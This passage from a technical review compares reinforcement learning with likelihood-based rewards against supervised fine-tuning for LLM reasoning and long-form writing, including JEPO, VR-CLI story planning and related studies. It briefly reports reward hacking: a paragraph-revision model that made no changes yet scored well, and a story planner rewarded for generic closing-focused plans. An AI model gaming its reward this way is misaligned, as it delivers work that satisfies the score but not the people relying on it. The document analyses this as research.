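Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed a method of this kind called JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization). They begin with the quantity that SFT would maximize if the model reasoned before answering, which is the log-probability of the reference averaged over all possible reasoning. Samples do not give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, because the average is inside the logarithm. Jensen's inequality provides a lower bound that is easier to work with:

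$$\log\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

The right side is the objective $J$ from above. Suppose again that the model writes one of two chains of thought equally often, and the reference has probability 0.8 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left side is $\log0.45$, or −0.80, and the right side is −1.26. The two sides are equal only if the reference is equally likely after every chain of thought the model might write.

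To narrow the gap, Tang and colleagues average the probabilities of $n$ rollouts before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\left[\log\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)\right]$$

In the example, this bound is −1.03 with two rollouts and −0.90 with four, and it approaches −0.80 as $n$ grows. The reward now belongs to the group as a whole. To give a single rollout credit, the program compares the group's score with the score of the group without that rollout:

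$$A_i=\log\frac1n\sum_{j}\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)-\log\frac1{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)$$

The SFT term changes too. Differentiating the logarithm of the average gives each rollout a weight equal to its share of the group's total probability. For the four rollouts above, before any normalization, the results are:

| Reasoning | Credit, plain log-probability | Credit, JEPO | SFT weight, plain log-probability | SFT weight, JEPO |
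|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.67 | +1.79 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| B | +2.00 | −0.16 | 0.25 | 0.118 |
| C | −2.00 | −0.28 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| D | −4.67 | −0.29 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

JEPO trains the model to write the reference mainly after the best reasoning in the group. On long answers, where small differences in each token's probability compound into large ratios, it also gives nearly all the positive credit to one rollout. But the credit doesn't shrink toward zero as VeriFree's does, because it depends on ratios of probabilities.

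### JEPO's results

The experiments used the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, with four rollouts per prompt. On the MATH benchmark, JEPO reached about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with an answer checker. With the 70B model, it did slightly better, at about 70%.

Tang and colleagues then trained the 70B model on about 22,000 problems whose answers are often whole formulas. The checker could not handle at least 40% of them. In testing, an LLM judge reviewed the answers that the checker rejected, and JEPO was slightly more accurate than reinforcement learning with the checker, mainly on the problems that the checker could not handle. SFT on the dataset's worked solutions also improved the model, but generally less than the reinforcement learning runs did. This baseline is better than SFT on bare answers because worked solutions include reasoning. However, they differed in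 style from the step-by-step solutions the model had already learned to write, and SFT initially lowered its accuracy.

The third dataset contained 58,088 mathematical proofs, which have no short final answer to check. Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with SFT on the proofs, measuring the likelihood each model assigned to the proofs in a test set. At both model sizes, JEPO did better than SFT after the same number of passes over the data, and it kept its lead when progress leveled off. Their estimate of JEPO's likelihood is a lower bound, so the measurement should not favor JEPO.

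JEPO uses more compute than SFT for the same number of passes, because it also generates four chains of thought for each proof and processes the proof after each one. The learning rate may also have been too low for SFT. Tang and colleagues chose a rate of 0.0000004 by doubling a smaller value until they could no longer speed up training without hurting performance. They say that they used identical settings throughout, so SFT may have run at this rate too.

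Another experiment on proofs varied the weight of JEPO's SFT term. The 70B model improved much more slowly when the weight was 0.01 instead of about 1, and its likelihood leveled off at a worse value when the term was removed. JEPO's advantage over SFT on proofs therefore depended on including the SFT term.

### The objection to full weight

Zhou and colleagues object to a weight of 1 because the model would learn to write 6 even after reasoning that ends with 7 apples. They also say that such methods consistently did worse than training with a verifier. That holds for the version of JEPO with one rollout inside the logarithm, but the version with several rollouts roughly matched training with a verifier on MATH test problems.

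The objection also applies less to the second version. If one rollout in the group reaches 6, it receives most of the SFT weight, and the one that reached 7 receives little. But if all four rollouts are wrong, the weights still add up to 1, so the model learns to write 6 after bad reasoning.

Tang and colleagues found some support for the objection in their own experiments. On MATH, the best weights for the SFT term were between 0 and 0.01. They suspect larger weights let the model memorize the answer regardless of its reasoning. On proofs, a weight of about 1 worked best. They think memorization is less of a risk there, and that the reasoning usually only outlines the proof, so the model still has to learn to write it. The SFT term thus seems to help most on the long answers for which researchers adopted log-probability rewards.

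### A direct comparison with SFT

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Ariel Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta and two universities compared these rewards under the same conditions. They used two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and four datasets. Two of the datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), had short mathematical answers. The other two, NuminaProof (about 50,000 proofs) and Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions), had mostly long answers.

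The rewards were correctness, the probability of the reference, its log-probability, the per-token means of both, and JEPO. The SFT baseline trained the model to give the reference immediately after the prompt. Every reinforcement learning run with a likelihood reward included the gradient of the reward itself, which adds a supervised term to the update. For the mean token probability, this term is the DFT update of Wu and colleagues, with reasoning added to the prompt. RLPR uses the same basic reward without such a term, so this experiment did not test RLPR as its developers run it.

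The next table gives the results on long answers. Each cell shows perplexity on held-out references, with the average number of reasoning tokens in parentheses. The token counts include formatting, which accounts for all 5 tokens in the SFT row.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
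| Probability | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
| SFT | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

The probability reward left both models almost unchanged on proofs, as the calculation with vanishing probabilities predicts. On Alpaca, it changed both models but made Llama worse. Some Alpaca answers are short, and the models may have learned mostly from those.

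The log-probability reward matched SFT to two decimal places in all four cases. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, only a few more than the formatting uses. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that these methods "effectively become SFT". With no reasoning left, the first term of the gradient has nothing useful to reinforce, and the second term is the SFT gradient.

A second measurement supports this interpretation. The researchers calculated the references' log-probability with one chain of thought per prompt, then averaged over 32. If different reasoning led to different predictions, the averaged figure would be higher. For Llama on proofs, both figures were −1.1124 per token, so whatever the model still wrote before its answer made no measurable difference.

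### Why mathematics came out differently

On the two mathematics datasets, the same reward preserved the reasoning. Accuracy here is the share of problems solved when the model always chooses the most likely next token:

| Accuracy (%) | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| SFT on final answers | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
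| Correctness reward | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability reward | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Reasoning tokens, untrained | 327 | 222 | 355 | 218 |
| Reasoning tokens, log-probability reward | 299 | 381 | 437 | 533 |

The reasoning became shorter early in training, then recovered. The models trained with the log-probability reward solved about three times as many problems as the SFT models. They also had lower perplexity on every dataset, for example 2.21 compared with 2.63 for Llama on MATH. Reasoning therefore made the references more predictable than SFT alone did.

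As in the comparison with NOVER, the SFT models had to answer without reasoning, so the size of the accuracy gap is weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself. The researchers had also removed the worked solutions from MATH, so SFT could not learn from them. The contrast between datasets is still informative, because the same SFT baseline, also without reasoning, was as good as reinforcement learning on long answers and far worse on short ones.

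The log-probability reward's one weakness in mathematics was lower accuracy when the models sampled answers according to their probabilities. Llama's accuracy on MATH was 34.7% with this reward and 41.4% with the probability reward, while Qwen's was 44.2% and 53.3%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the logarithm penalizes confident errors so heavily that the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer. The effect Zhou and colleagues warn about could also contribute, since a model trained to write 6 after reasoning that leads to 7 learns to give some probability to answers its reasoning doesn't support.

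### What removed the reasoning

To find out why the reasoning shrank, the researchers sampled 1,000 chains of thought from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems. Within a problem, longer reasoning tended to make the reference less likely, both for proofs and for MATH. The algorithm compares rollouts only within a problem, so it initially favored short reasoning. Pooling all the proof problems gave a slightly positive correlation, but that figure also reflects differences between problems. When the researchers used the reference's probability instead of its log-probability, the correlation within MATH problems was slightly positive, and that reward produced no early drop in length.

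This explains how the collapse begins, but not why reasoning recovers in mathematics and stays short elsewhere. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation. One of their hypotheses is that long reasoning takes longer to train because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens deserve credit. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this idea. On multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, rewards for correct and incorrect rollouts became more alike as the reasoning grew longer. The variation within each group also shrank, which left GRPO less to learn from.

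They also hypothesize that the model can reason internally while it writes a long answer, but that a short answer has too few tokens for this, so the model needs a written chain of thought. They propose testing this with datasets of intermediate-length answers.

A simpler possibility is that in proofs, as in essays, the earlier text of the reference predicts what comes next better than the model's own plan does. Measurements by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, also suggest this. In the long references they inspected, typically only 2% to 3% of the tokens had a likelihood that varied noticeably with the reasoning, which would be six to nine tokens in a 300-token answer.

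### Attempts to keep the reasoning

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three ways to stop the collapse on long answers. One penalized the model for each token its reasoning fell short of a threshold, set at 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. They chose the size of the penalty to roughly cancel what the model had gained by shortening its reasoning in the first 40 steps. Another was a stronger KL penalty. These two methods kept the reasoning longer but made the references less likely.

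The third was a warm start. The untrained model predicted references better directly after the question than after its own reasoning, perhaps because it was not used to writing proofs after a chain of thought. The researchers therefore collected reasoning from the untrained Llama model, placed the reference proofs after it, and ran SFT only on the proofs. When they applied reinforcement learning after this, the reasoning settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5. Perplexity stayed close to that of the SFT baseline and was no better with equal compute.

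Unfamiliar formatting therefore does not fully explain the collapse. Even when the model kept reasoning, it predicted the references no better than a model that did not reason, so a reward that measures only this prediction did little to favor the longer text.

### The conflict with JEPO

JEPO beat SFT on proofs in the experiments by Tang and colleagues but only equaled it in those by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Both groups took their proofs from the same collection, NuminaMath-1.5, but trained very differently:

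| | Tang and colleagues | Kwiatkowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, both 3B |
| Prompts per update | 128 (8B) or 64 (70B) | 8 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000004 | 0.00001 |
| KL penalty | 0.001 | none in the main runs |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also note that the earlier runs lasted about ten times as long. They think JEPO may eventually outperform SFT on long answers, but with much more compute than reinforcement learning needs on short ones. Larger models may also write more helpful outlines for the proof that follows.

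The difference could also come from the SFT baselines. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained theirs at a learning rate 25 times as high as the one Tang and colleagues report. If the lower rate kept SFT from reaching its best result, part of JEPO's lead in the earlier experiments would be due to a weak baseline. Longer SFT runs on the same large models at several learning rates would show how much of the lead remains.

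### Likelihood and quality

Both comparisons on proofs measured the likelihood the models assigned to the reference texts. SFT directly maximizes this likelihood, so SFT should be hardest to beat on this measure. The measure also doesn't show whether the models' own proofs are correct. Reinforcement learning could improve those proofs without making the references more likely, or the reverse. Tang and colleagues did not grade generated proofs because even leading models were unreliable at assessing them at the time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues reported only likelihoods and lengths for the long answers, although an LLM judge could have compared the answers to Alpaca's general instructions.

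Xu and colleagues did evaluate the outputs. They trained models to revise scientific paragraphs in response to reviewers' comments and to answer medical questions, using references hundreds of tokens long. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement. All the runs used GRPO, which treats the reward as a fixed number, so none had an SFT term.

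| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| Mean token probability | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| Probability weighted toward informative tokens | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| The same, with checks and filtering | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Rewarding the mean log-probability did not improve the starting model on either task, while rewarding the mean token probability helped a little. In the perplexity results on proofs and Alpaca, the log-probability reward had been slightly better. The ranking of the two rewards therefore depends on whether the test measures likelihood or quality, though the SFT term in the earlier runs may also have affected the ranking.

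Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the log-probability reward to very unlikely tokens, which often reflect a mismatch in style or formatting. If the probability of one such token rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, its log-probability increases by 2.3. A rise from 0.1 to 1 adds the same amount, although it might mean the model has worked out a key point. In one paragraph-revision example, one chain of thought correctly identified that a section had moved, and another gave up. The average log-probability was still higher with the second, largely because the first made the single token "2" less likely.

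Their solution gives more weight to reference tokens whose probability varies strongly between rollouts and limits the influence of tokens that are almost certain or almost impossible. On the three tasks with the largest speedups, this reward reached a given level of quality in a third to half as many steps as the plain mean probability. The model could still exploit it, and on paragraph revision it sometimes stopped making any changes but still earned high rewards. The full method therefore rejects a group of rollouts if they fail basic yes-or-no requirements that the model wrote for the task, and it trains only on prompts where the reasoning makes a clear difference.

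The full method also produced better outputs than SFT on the references for both tasks, and SFT made paragraph revision worse than before training. These results compare judged quality, which the perplexity comparisons could not do. But the gain over SFT cannot be credited to the likelihood reward alone, because the full method also used extra checks and a selected set of prompts, and SFT on bare references gives a reasoning model no practice in reasoning.

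The same difficulty affects later work on creative writing. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) reward each rollout by the number of others in its group that make the reference less likely, which avoids the extreme values of raw log-probabilities. They also reward the number of times the model reconsiders, marked by words such as "wait", in a way that makes the reference more likely. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B on tests of writing and mathematics rose from 18.5 to 41.0, with LLM judges grading the writing. However, the model first had five passes of SFT on 20,000 examples with reasoning generated by the larger Qwen3-32B, so the gain combines the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning.

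## Rewarding only the plan for the next chapter of a story

On long answers, models trained with a log-probability reward mostly stopped reasoning and ended up like SFT models, because the gradient also trained them to predict the reference. Using a frozen model as the scorer removes that part of the gradient. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses a frozen scorer to train a model that plans the next chapter of a novel. The reward depends on how much the plan helps the scorer predict the chapter the author wrote. Readers tended to prefer chapters written from the trained model's plans, but the study was small, and some plans earned high rewards without being good.

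### The task

Gurung and Lapata bought 30 novels published in or after 2024 and used 22 for training (1,004 chapters), 4 for validation and 4 for testing (181 chapters). For each chapter, the prompt contains the previous chapter, a summary of the story so far, descriptions of three main characters, a sketch of the whole book and a synopsis of the chapter to be written. The synopsis is about 7% as long as the chapter, so it outlines roughly what should happen and the model has to work out the details.

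One copy of the model, the planner, reasons about this material and then writes a detailed plan. A second copy, the generator, writes the chapter from the same material and the plan. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a version of Qwen2.5 for long inputs, and some used a 3B model.

### The reward

Gurung and Lapata call their reward VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement). It compares the generator's perplexity on the true chapter $y$ with and without the plan $a$, given the story material $x$:

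$$I=\left[1-\frac{\text{PPL}(y\mid x,a)}{\text{PPL}(y\mid x)}\right]\times100$$

The improvement $I$ is a percentage, which the training program converts to one of four rewards:

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

If a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, for example, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. This small change applies to every token, so over a chapter of 2,500 tokens, roughly the average length, it makes the whole text about $10^{16}$ times as likely.

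For changes this small, $I$ is almost exactly 100 times the gain in average log-probability per token. VR-CLI is therefore a log-probability reward sorted into bands. The bands stop GRPO from turning a difference between 1.2% and 1.3% into an update, and they limit how much a plan can gain from a few very unlikely tokens. They also give some credit early in training, when useful plans are rare. Before training, the 7B model's plans made the true chapter slightly harder to predict, with an average $I$ of −0.06%.

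### What the frozen generator rules out

The generator is a copy of the planner from the start of training, and its parameters never change. The reward for a given plan is therefore a fixed number, and the gradient has only one term:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{t}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(t\mid x)\big]$$

Here $t$ is everything the planner writes, including the plan. This gradient lacks the SFT term found in those of VeriFree and JEPO, because $R$ doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. No update uses the words of the true chapter as a target, and the chapter affects training only through $R$, which takes one of four values for each plan.

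RLPR also has no SFT term, but its scorer is the current policy, so the same reasoning can receive a different reward later in training. *NOVER* is an intermediate case because its separate scorer slowly follows the policy. An older method in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024) trains one model to write the reasoning and predict the answer, so its objective includes fine-tuning on the answer.

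The reasoning also stayed long. The 7B planner averaged 777 words before training and 796 afterwards, and the 3B planner went from 846 to 722. A likely reason is that the generator can't learn to predict chapters without help, so the planner can raise its reward only by writing better plans. The lowest band may also help by giving no reward to an empty plan, even though its improvement of about zero would be better than the average plan's at the start of training.

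SFT in disguise is therefore a much weaker explanation here than for other log-probability rewards. In principle, the planner could still learn to imitate the chapter, because the plan that best predicts a chapter is the chapter itself. It could write up to 2,048 tokens, enough for much of a typical chapter. But it could reproduce a chapter only if it had memorized the book, and Gurung and Lapata chose recent books to avoid this. They found little evidence that the Qwen models had been trained on them.

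### What readers preferred

The human evaluation compared four ways of producing a chapter with the 7B model. In three of them, the generator worked from a trained planner's plans, from an untrained planner's plans, or without a plan. In the fourth, the SFT baseline, Gurung and Lapata fine-tuned the generator on the true chapters and had it write without a plan.

People who worked in creative writing read the story material and two versions of a chapter, then chose the one they preferred overall. Each comparison covered five chapters from each of the four test books, with one judgment per chapter. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

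| First version and second version | First preferred | Second preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plan and SFT | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Trained plan and no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained plan and untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| Untrained plan and no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| SFT and no plan | 3 | 17 | 0 |

Excluding ties, readers chose the trained plan over no plan 76.5% of the time (13 to 4) and over the untrained plan 64.7% of the time (11 to 6). The second comparison matters more for judging reinforcement learning, since only the training differed, but its result is less certain. If readers had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about 5% of the time.

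Readers also often disagreed. Three people judged the same 20 pairs of chapters, written with untrained plans or without plans. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.21 for overall quality and 0.06 for language use.

With the 3B model, readers preferred chapters written from trained plans to those written from untrained plans by 10 to 6, but to those written without a plan by only 9 to 8. For creativity and language, they more often chose the chapters from untrained plans. The smaller planner may not have learned enough, since even after training its plans made the true chapters harder to predict in every genre except science fiction.

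The lopsided win over SFT is weak evidence for reinforcement learning, because SFT made the generator much worse. The fine-tuned model's chapters were often repetitive, and readers still disliked them after a program cut off the most obvious loops. Gurung and Lapata suspect that the model overfitted and that SFT would do better with much more data. They chose the SFT checkpoint by its loss on the validation books, which does not measure whether a model repeats itself when writing a whole chapter.

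SFT also trained a different part of the system, the generator that writes the prose, while reinforcement learning trained the planner. A better-matched baseline would again be SFT on the model's own best outputs, here the untrained planner's plans that most improve the prediction of the true chapter. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) takes a related approach to creative writing, working backwards from good texts to reasoning that could have led to them.

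### Differences between genres

Gurung and Lapata report that the benefit was greatest for science fiction and fantasy. Their measurements support this for science fiction only. The table shows the average improvement in perplexity on the test books for the 7B model:

| | Science fiction | Historical | Romance | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained plans | 1.68% | 0.60% | 0.91% | 1.11% |
| Untrained plans | 0.68% | −0.33% | 0.27% | 0.50% |
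| Gain from training | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Fantasy had the second-highest score after training but gained the least from it. Historical fiction gained almost as much as science fiction.

There are too few human judgments in each genre to draw firm conclusions. In science fiction, readers preferred the trained plan to no plan in all five comparisons, but all five came from one book. In fantasy, they preferred each option four times, with two ties. Against untrained plans, the trained plans won 60% of comparisons in science fiction, fantasy and romance and 50% in historical fiction, counting ties, so there is no clear sign that training helped one genre more than another.

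### High scores for poor plans

A plan might raise the score by giving away details of the chapter. With or without the plan, the generator's prompt already contains much of that information, since the synopsis states the main events and the sketch covers the rest of the book. Repeating it in the plan could still help a 7B model find the relevant facts in a prompt of several thousand tokens.

The trained planner did copy more from its prompt. The share of three-word sequences in its output that did not appear in the prompt fell from 60.7% to 29.8%. Overlap with the character descriptions rose the most, while overlap with the synopsis barely changed. Choosing the right facts about a character is a legitimate part of planning, so the extra copying alone does not show that the planner was exploiting the reward. By the same measure, the chapters were as original after training as before, at about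 77%.

A more worrying example in the paper concerns a chapter in which girls in a home for unwed mothers cast a spell that makes a doctor vomit. The untrained planner described these events in order, and its plan improved the prediction by 1.50%. The trained planner's plan mentioned the spell, then jumped to the end of the book, where a character reunites with her daughter. Nine of its sentences began with "The chapter ends with", and several described only a sense of closure or satisfaction. This plan improved the prediction by 2.58% and earned the maximum reward.

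The reward clearly failed in this case. Across 60 comparisons among chapters written with a trained model's plan, an untrained model's plan or no plan, the correlation between the improvement and readers' preferences was 0.33. That makes the score useful on average, but many bad plans can still score highly. Readers also judged only the finished chapters, and the generator may write a decent chapter from a poor plan because it still has the synopsis.

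### Penalizing generic plans

The same group confirmed the problem later that year. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that planners trained with VR-CLI drifted toward repetitive, generic writing advice. They therefore subtracted part of the plan's improvement on a random chapter $c'$ from another book:

$$R=I(x,y,a)-0.5\,I(x,c',a)$$

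A plan that makes both the true chapter and a random one 1% easier to predict now earns 0.5, while one that helps only with the true chapter earns 1. All the plans in a GRPO group are scored against the same random chapter, so the choice of chapter doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage. The ratio of distinct words to total words in the final plans was roughly three times as high as with the original reward. In a published example, the new plan described a particular interrogation and the heroine's worry about her brother, whereas the old one kept repeating how the chapter would end.

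With this reward, the 7B model's score rose from 0.067 to 0.666. Its output shrank only from 832 to 721 tokens, so the reasoning again stayed long. The score does not prove that the plans became specific, because a generic plan that improved both chapters by 1.33% would get the same score. The greater variety makes generic plans a less likely explanation.

Human readers again compared chapters from the different planners, with 20 judgments for each pair of methods. The planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did better overall than the untrained one. This is the second result in the same direction, which makes a real gain in quality more plausible, although both results come from the same group, task and collection of books. The comparison did not include SFT on the chapters or on selected plans.

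Most of that gain may not require long reasoning. The study mainly tested LiteReason, which replaces some of the written reasoning with vectors that the model feeds back to itself. LiteReason used 193 tokens, counting those vectors, and kept 69% of the improvement in score. Its chapters ranked second with readers. The frozen scorer prevented the collapse that occurred with other log-probability rewards, but evidently not all of the surviving text was useful.

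### Other work on long texts

Few later studies isolate the effect of a frozen scorer on long writing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a frozen scorer used in chemistry, where a method called RTRL rewards an output if the frozen model can reconstruct the original input from it.

OPERA, the creative-writing method by Jiang and colleagues, relies on the model's own log-probabilities instead of a clearly separate scorer. It also measures the likelihood of the reference after both the reasoning and the model's finished answer, so an answer that resembles the reference can help its own score. Its results do separate the SFT stage from the reinforcement learning stage. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on three writing tests graded by LLM judges:

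| Training | HelloBench, text generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 36.1 | 67.2 | 76.1 |
| SFT only | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

SFT alone did better than reinforcement learning alone on all three tests. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT raised every score, but only the WritingBench gain is larger than the reported standard deviations. The SFT data also included reasoning from a larger model, so the two methods were not compared on the same references. Reinforcement learning ran for only 26 steps, and a longer run might have raised the scores further.

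*POLARIS* (2026) uses human-written stories in nearly the opposite way. An LLM judge supplies the reward, and the training program adds a human story to each GRPO group. The story doesn't affect the group's average, but it receives its own advantage. When that advantage is positive, the update makes the story's tokens more likely, as SFT would. Human readers clearly preferred the trained 9B model to its starting point, but because the training imitates human stories directly, that preference can't show what the model learned from its own rollouts.

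## Which comparisons can tell the two apart

Most of the experiments described so far included SFT on the same references, but they differed in the amount of SFT and in how they measured the results. The last column of this table compares each method with SFT unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Reward | References | SFT on the same references, and its budget | Judge or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
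| BLEUBERI | Word overlap | People and models | Yes, with equal updates in the longer run | LLM | Behind on two models, level on one |
| RLVRR | Key phrases and style | GPT-4o-mini | Yes, three passes against one of GRPO | LLMs and programs | Ahead by 3.2 to 4.4 points |
| PrefBERT | Scorer trained on ratings | Reddit users, existing documents, an OpenAI model | Yes, three passes against one | GPT-4 and four of the researchers | Far ahead |
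| Tibetan experiments | Embedding similarity | Translations and headlines | Yes, three passes against one, after a short SFT stage | GPT-5.2 | Behind on translation, ahead on headlines |
| VeriFree | Probability | Short exam answers | No | Answer key | Level with a trained verifier |
| RLPR | Mean token probability | Short exam answers; GPT-4o-mini in a later test | Only in the later test, three passes against one | Answer key; LLMs and programs | Slightly ahead of a verifier; less than a point ahead of SFT |
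| NOVER | Rank by perplexity of the reference | Answers from several datasets | Yes, on the same examples but without reasoning | Task accuracy | Ahead by 8.4 points on average |
| JEPO | Log-probability, several rollouts | Proofs | Yes, equal passes | Likelihood of held-out proofs | Ahead |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Log-probability | Proofs and general instructions | Yes, with equal compute in one test | Perplexity | Level |
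| Direct Reasoning Optimization | Weighted token probability | Revised paragraphs, medical answers | Yes, but only the reinforcement learning runs had extra checks and selected prompts | Comparisons of outputs | Ahead |
| VR-CLI | Perplexity under a frozen model | Published novels | Yes, but SFT trained the prose writer instead of the planner | People in creative writing | Ahead, 18 to 2 |

Answer length and reasoning explain part of the pattern. In the comparisons with short references, models trained with reinforcement learning could reason before answering, while most SFT baselines could not. The performance gaps in those comparisons are therefore weak evidence for reinforcement learning itself.

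When references are long, it matters whether the gradient has a supervised term. The log-probability runs that matched SFT had this term at full weight, and their models had almost stopped reasoning. JEPO also has the term, and its lead over SFT on proofs depended on that term.

Other methods never use the words of a long reference as a training target, but most of their wins over SFT have another explanation. SFT made the model worse in the PrefBERT and VR-CLI experiments and on paragraph revision, so it was easy to beat. The reward also contained information that SFT never received in two experiments: keywords chosen by GPT-4o-mini in RLVRR and 19,000 quality ratings in PrefBERT. A BLEU reward adds no such information, and with the same number of updates it did no better than SFT. The main exception is the Tibetan headlines, where SFT had the same references and the judge still preferred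 reinforcement learning.

People compared the outputs of reinforcement learning with those of SFT only in the PrefBERT and VR-CLI experiments, and in both, SFT had damaged the model. So no human reader has confirmed, in any of these cases, that reinforcement learning beats SFT when SFT hasn't damaged the model.

### The information argument

It isn't obvious why reinforcement learning should ever beat supervised fine-tuning. A BLEU reward depends only on the reference and the model's own rollout, so the reference is the only outside source of information, and supervised fine-tuning already uses all of it. An embedding model or a trained scorer adds knowledge of its own, but then any advantage comes from that knowledge rather than from reinforcement learning.

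*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies the same puzzle for human preferences. One approach trains the policy directly on pairs of responses that people have compared. The other fits a reward model to the same pairs, then runs reinforcement learning. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling from the policy adds none.

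They prove that under ideal conditions the two approaches give the same policy. Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same functions, so that the best-fitting reward is the log-probability of a response under some policy $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus $H(\pi)$, which rewards randomness, then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi(y)]+H(\pi)=-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

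The right side is at most zero, and it equals zero only when $\pi=\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training on the pairs would produce.

They also prove that, with a linear loss, the average update of a method called SPIN equals the SFT update. SPIN treats the reference as the better response and a sample from the current model as the worse one. Lowering the probability of all the model's own samples with equal weight has no effect on average, so only the term that raises the reference's probability remains.

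In practice, however, the approach with a reward model works better. Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, which learns from pairs of responses. The offline version learned from the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and learned from the best and the worst. Both started from the same SFT model and took the same number of steps. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all the preference data or only a fraction.

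They tested several explanations, including that extra samples make the optimization easier even if they add no information. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results. They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple judge takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple judge. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

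If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which are very easy to write, and online training added about one point at most. The second replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L scores against a human-written summary. Predicting that score for a new prompt requires knowing what the human wrote, which is also enough to write the summary. Online training added nothing here, although another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

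This is the paper's most direct evidence about similarity rewards, but the setup differs from reference-based GRPO. The reward model had to predict ROUGE-L without access to the reference, and the baseline was DPO on ranked samples, not SFT on the references. In BLEUBERI, a program computes the score exactly from the reference. No reward model has to be learned, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a gain over SFT.

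The information argument is also limited to what an ideal learner could learn from the data. Real training runs have few examples and few updates, so SFT and GRPO can produce different models even when the information is the same. The best-studied difference is in how much the model forgets.

### Whether on-policy training forgets less

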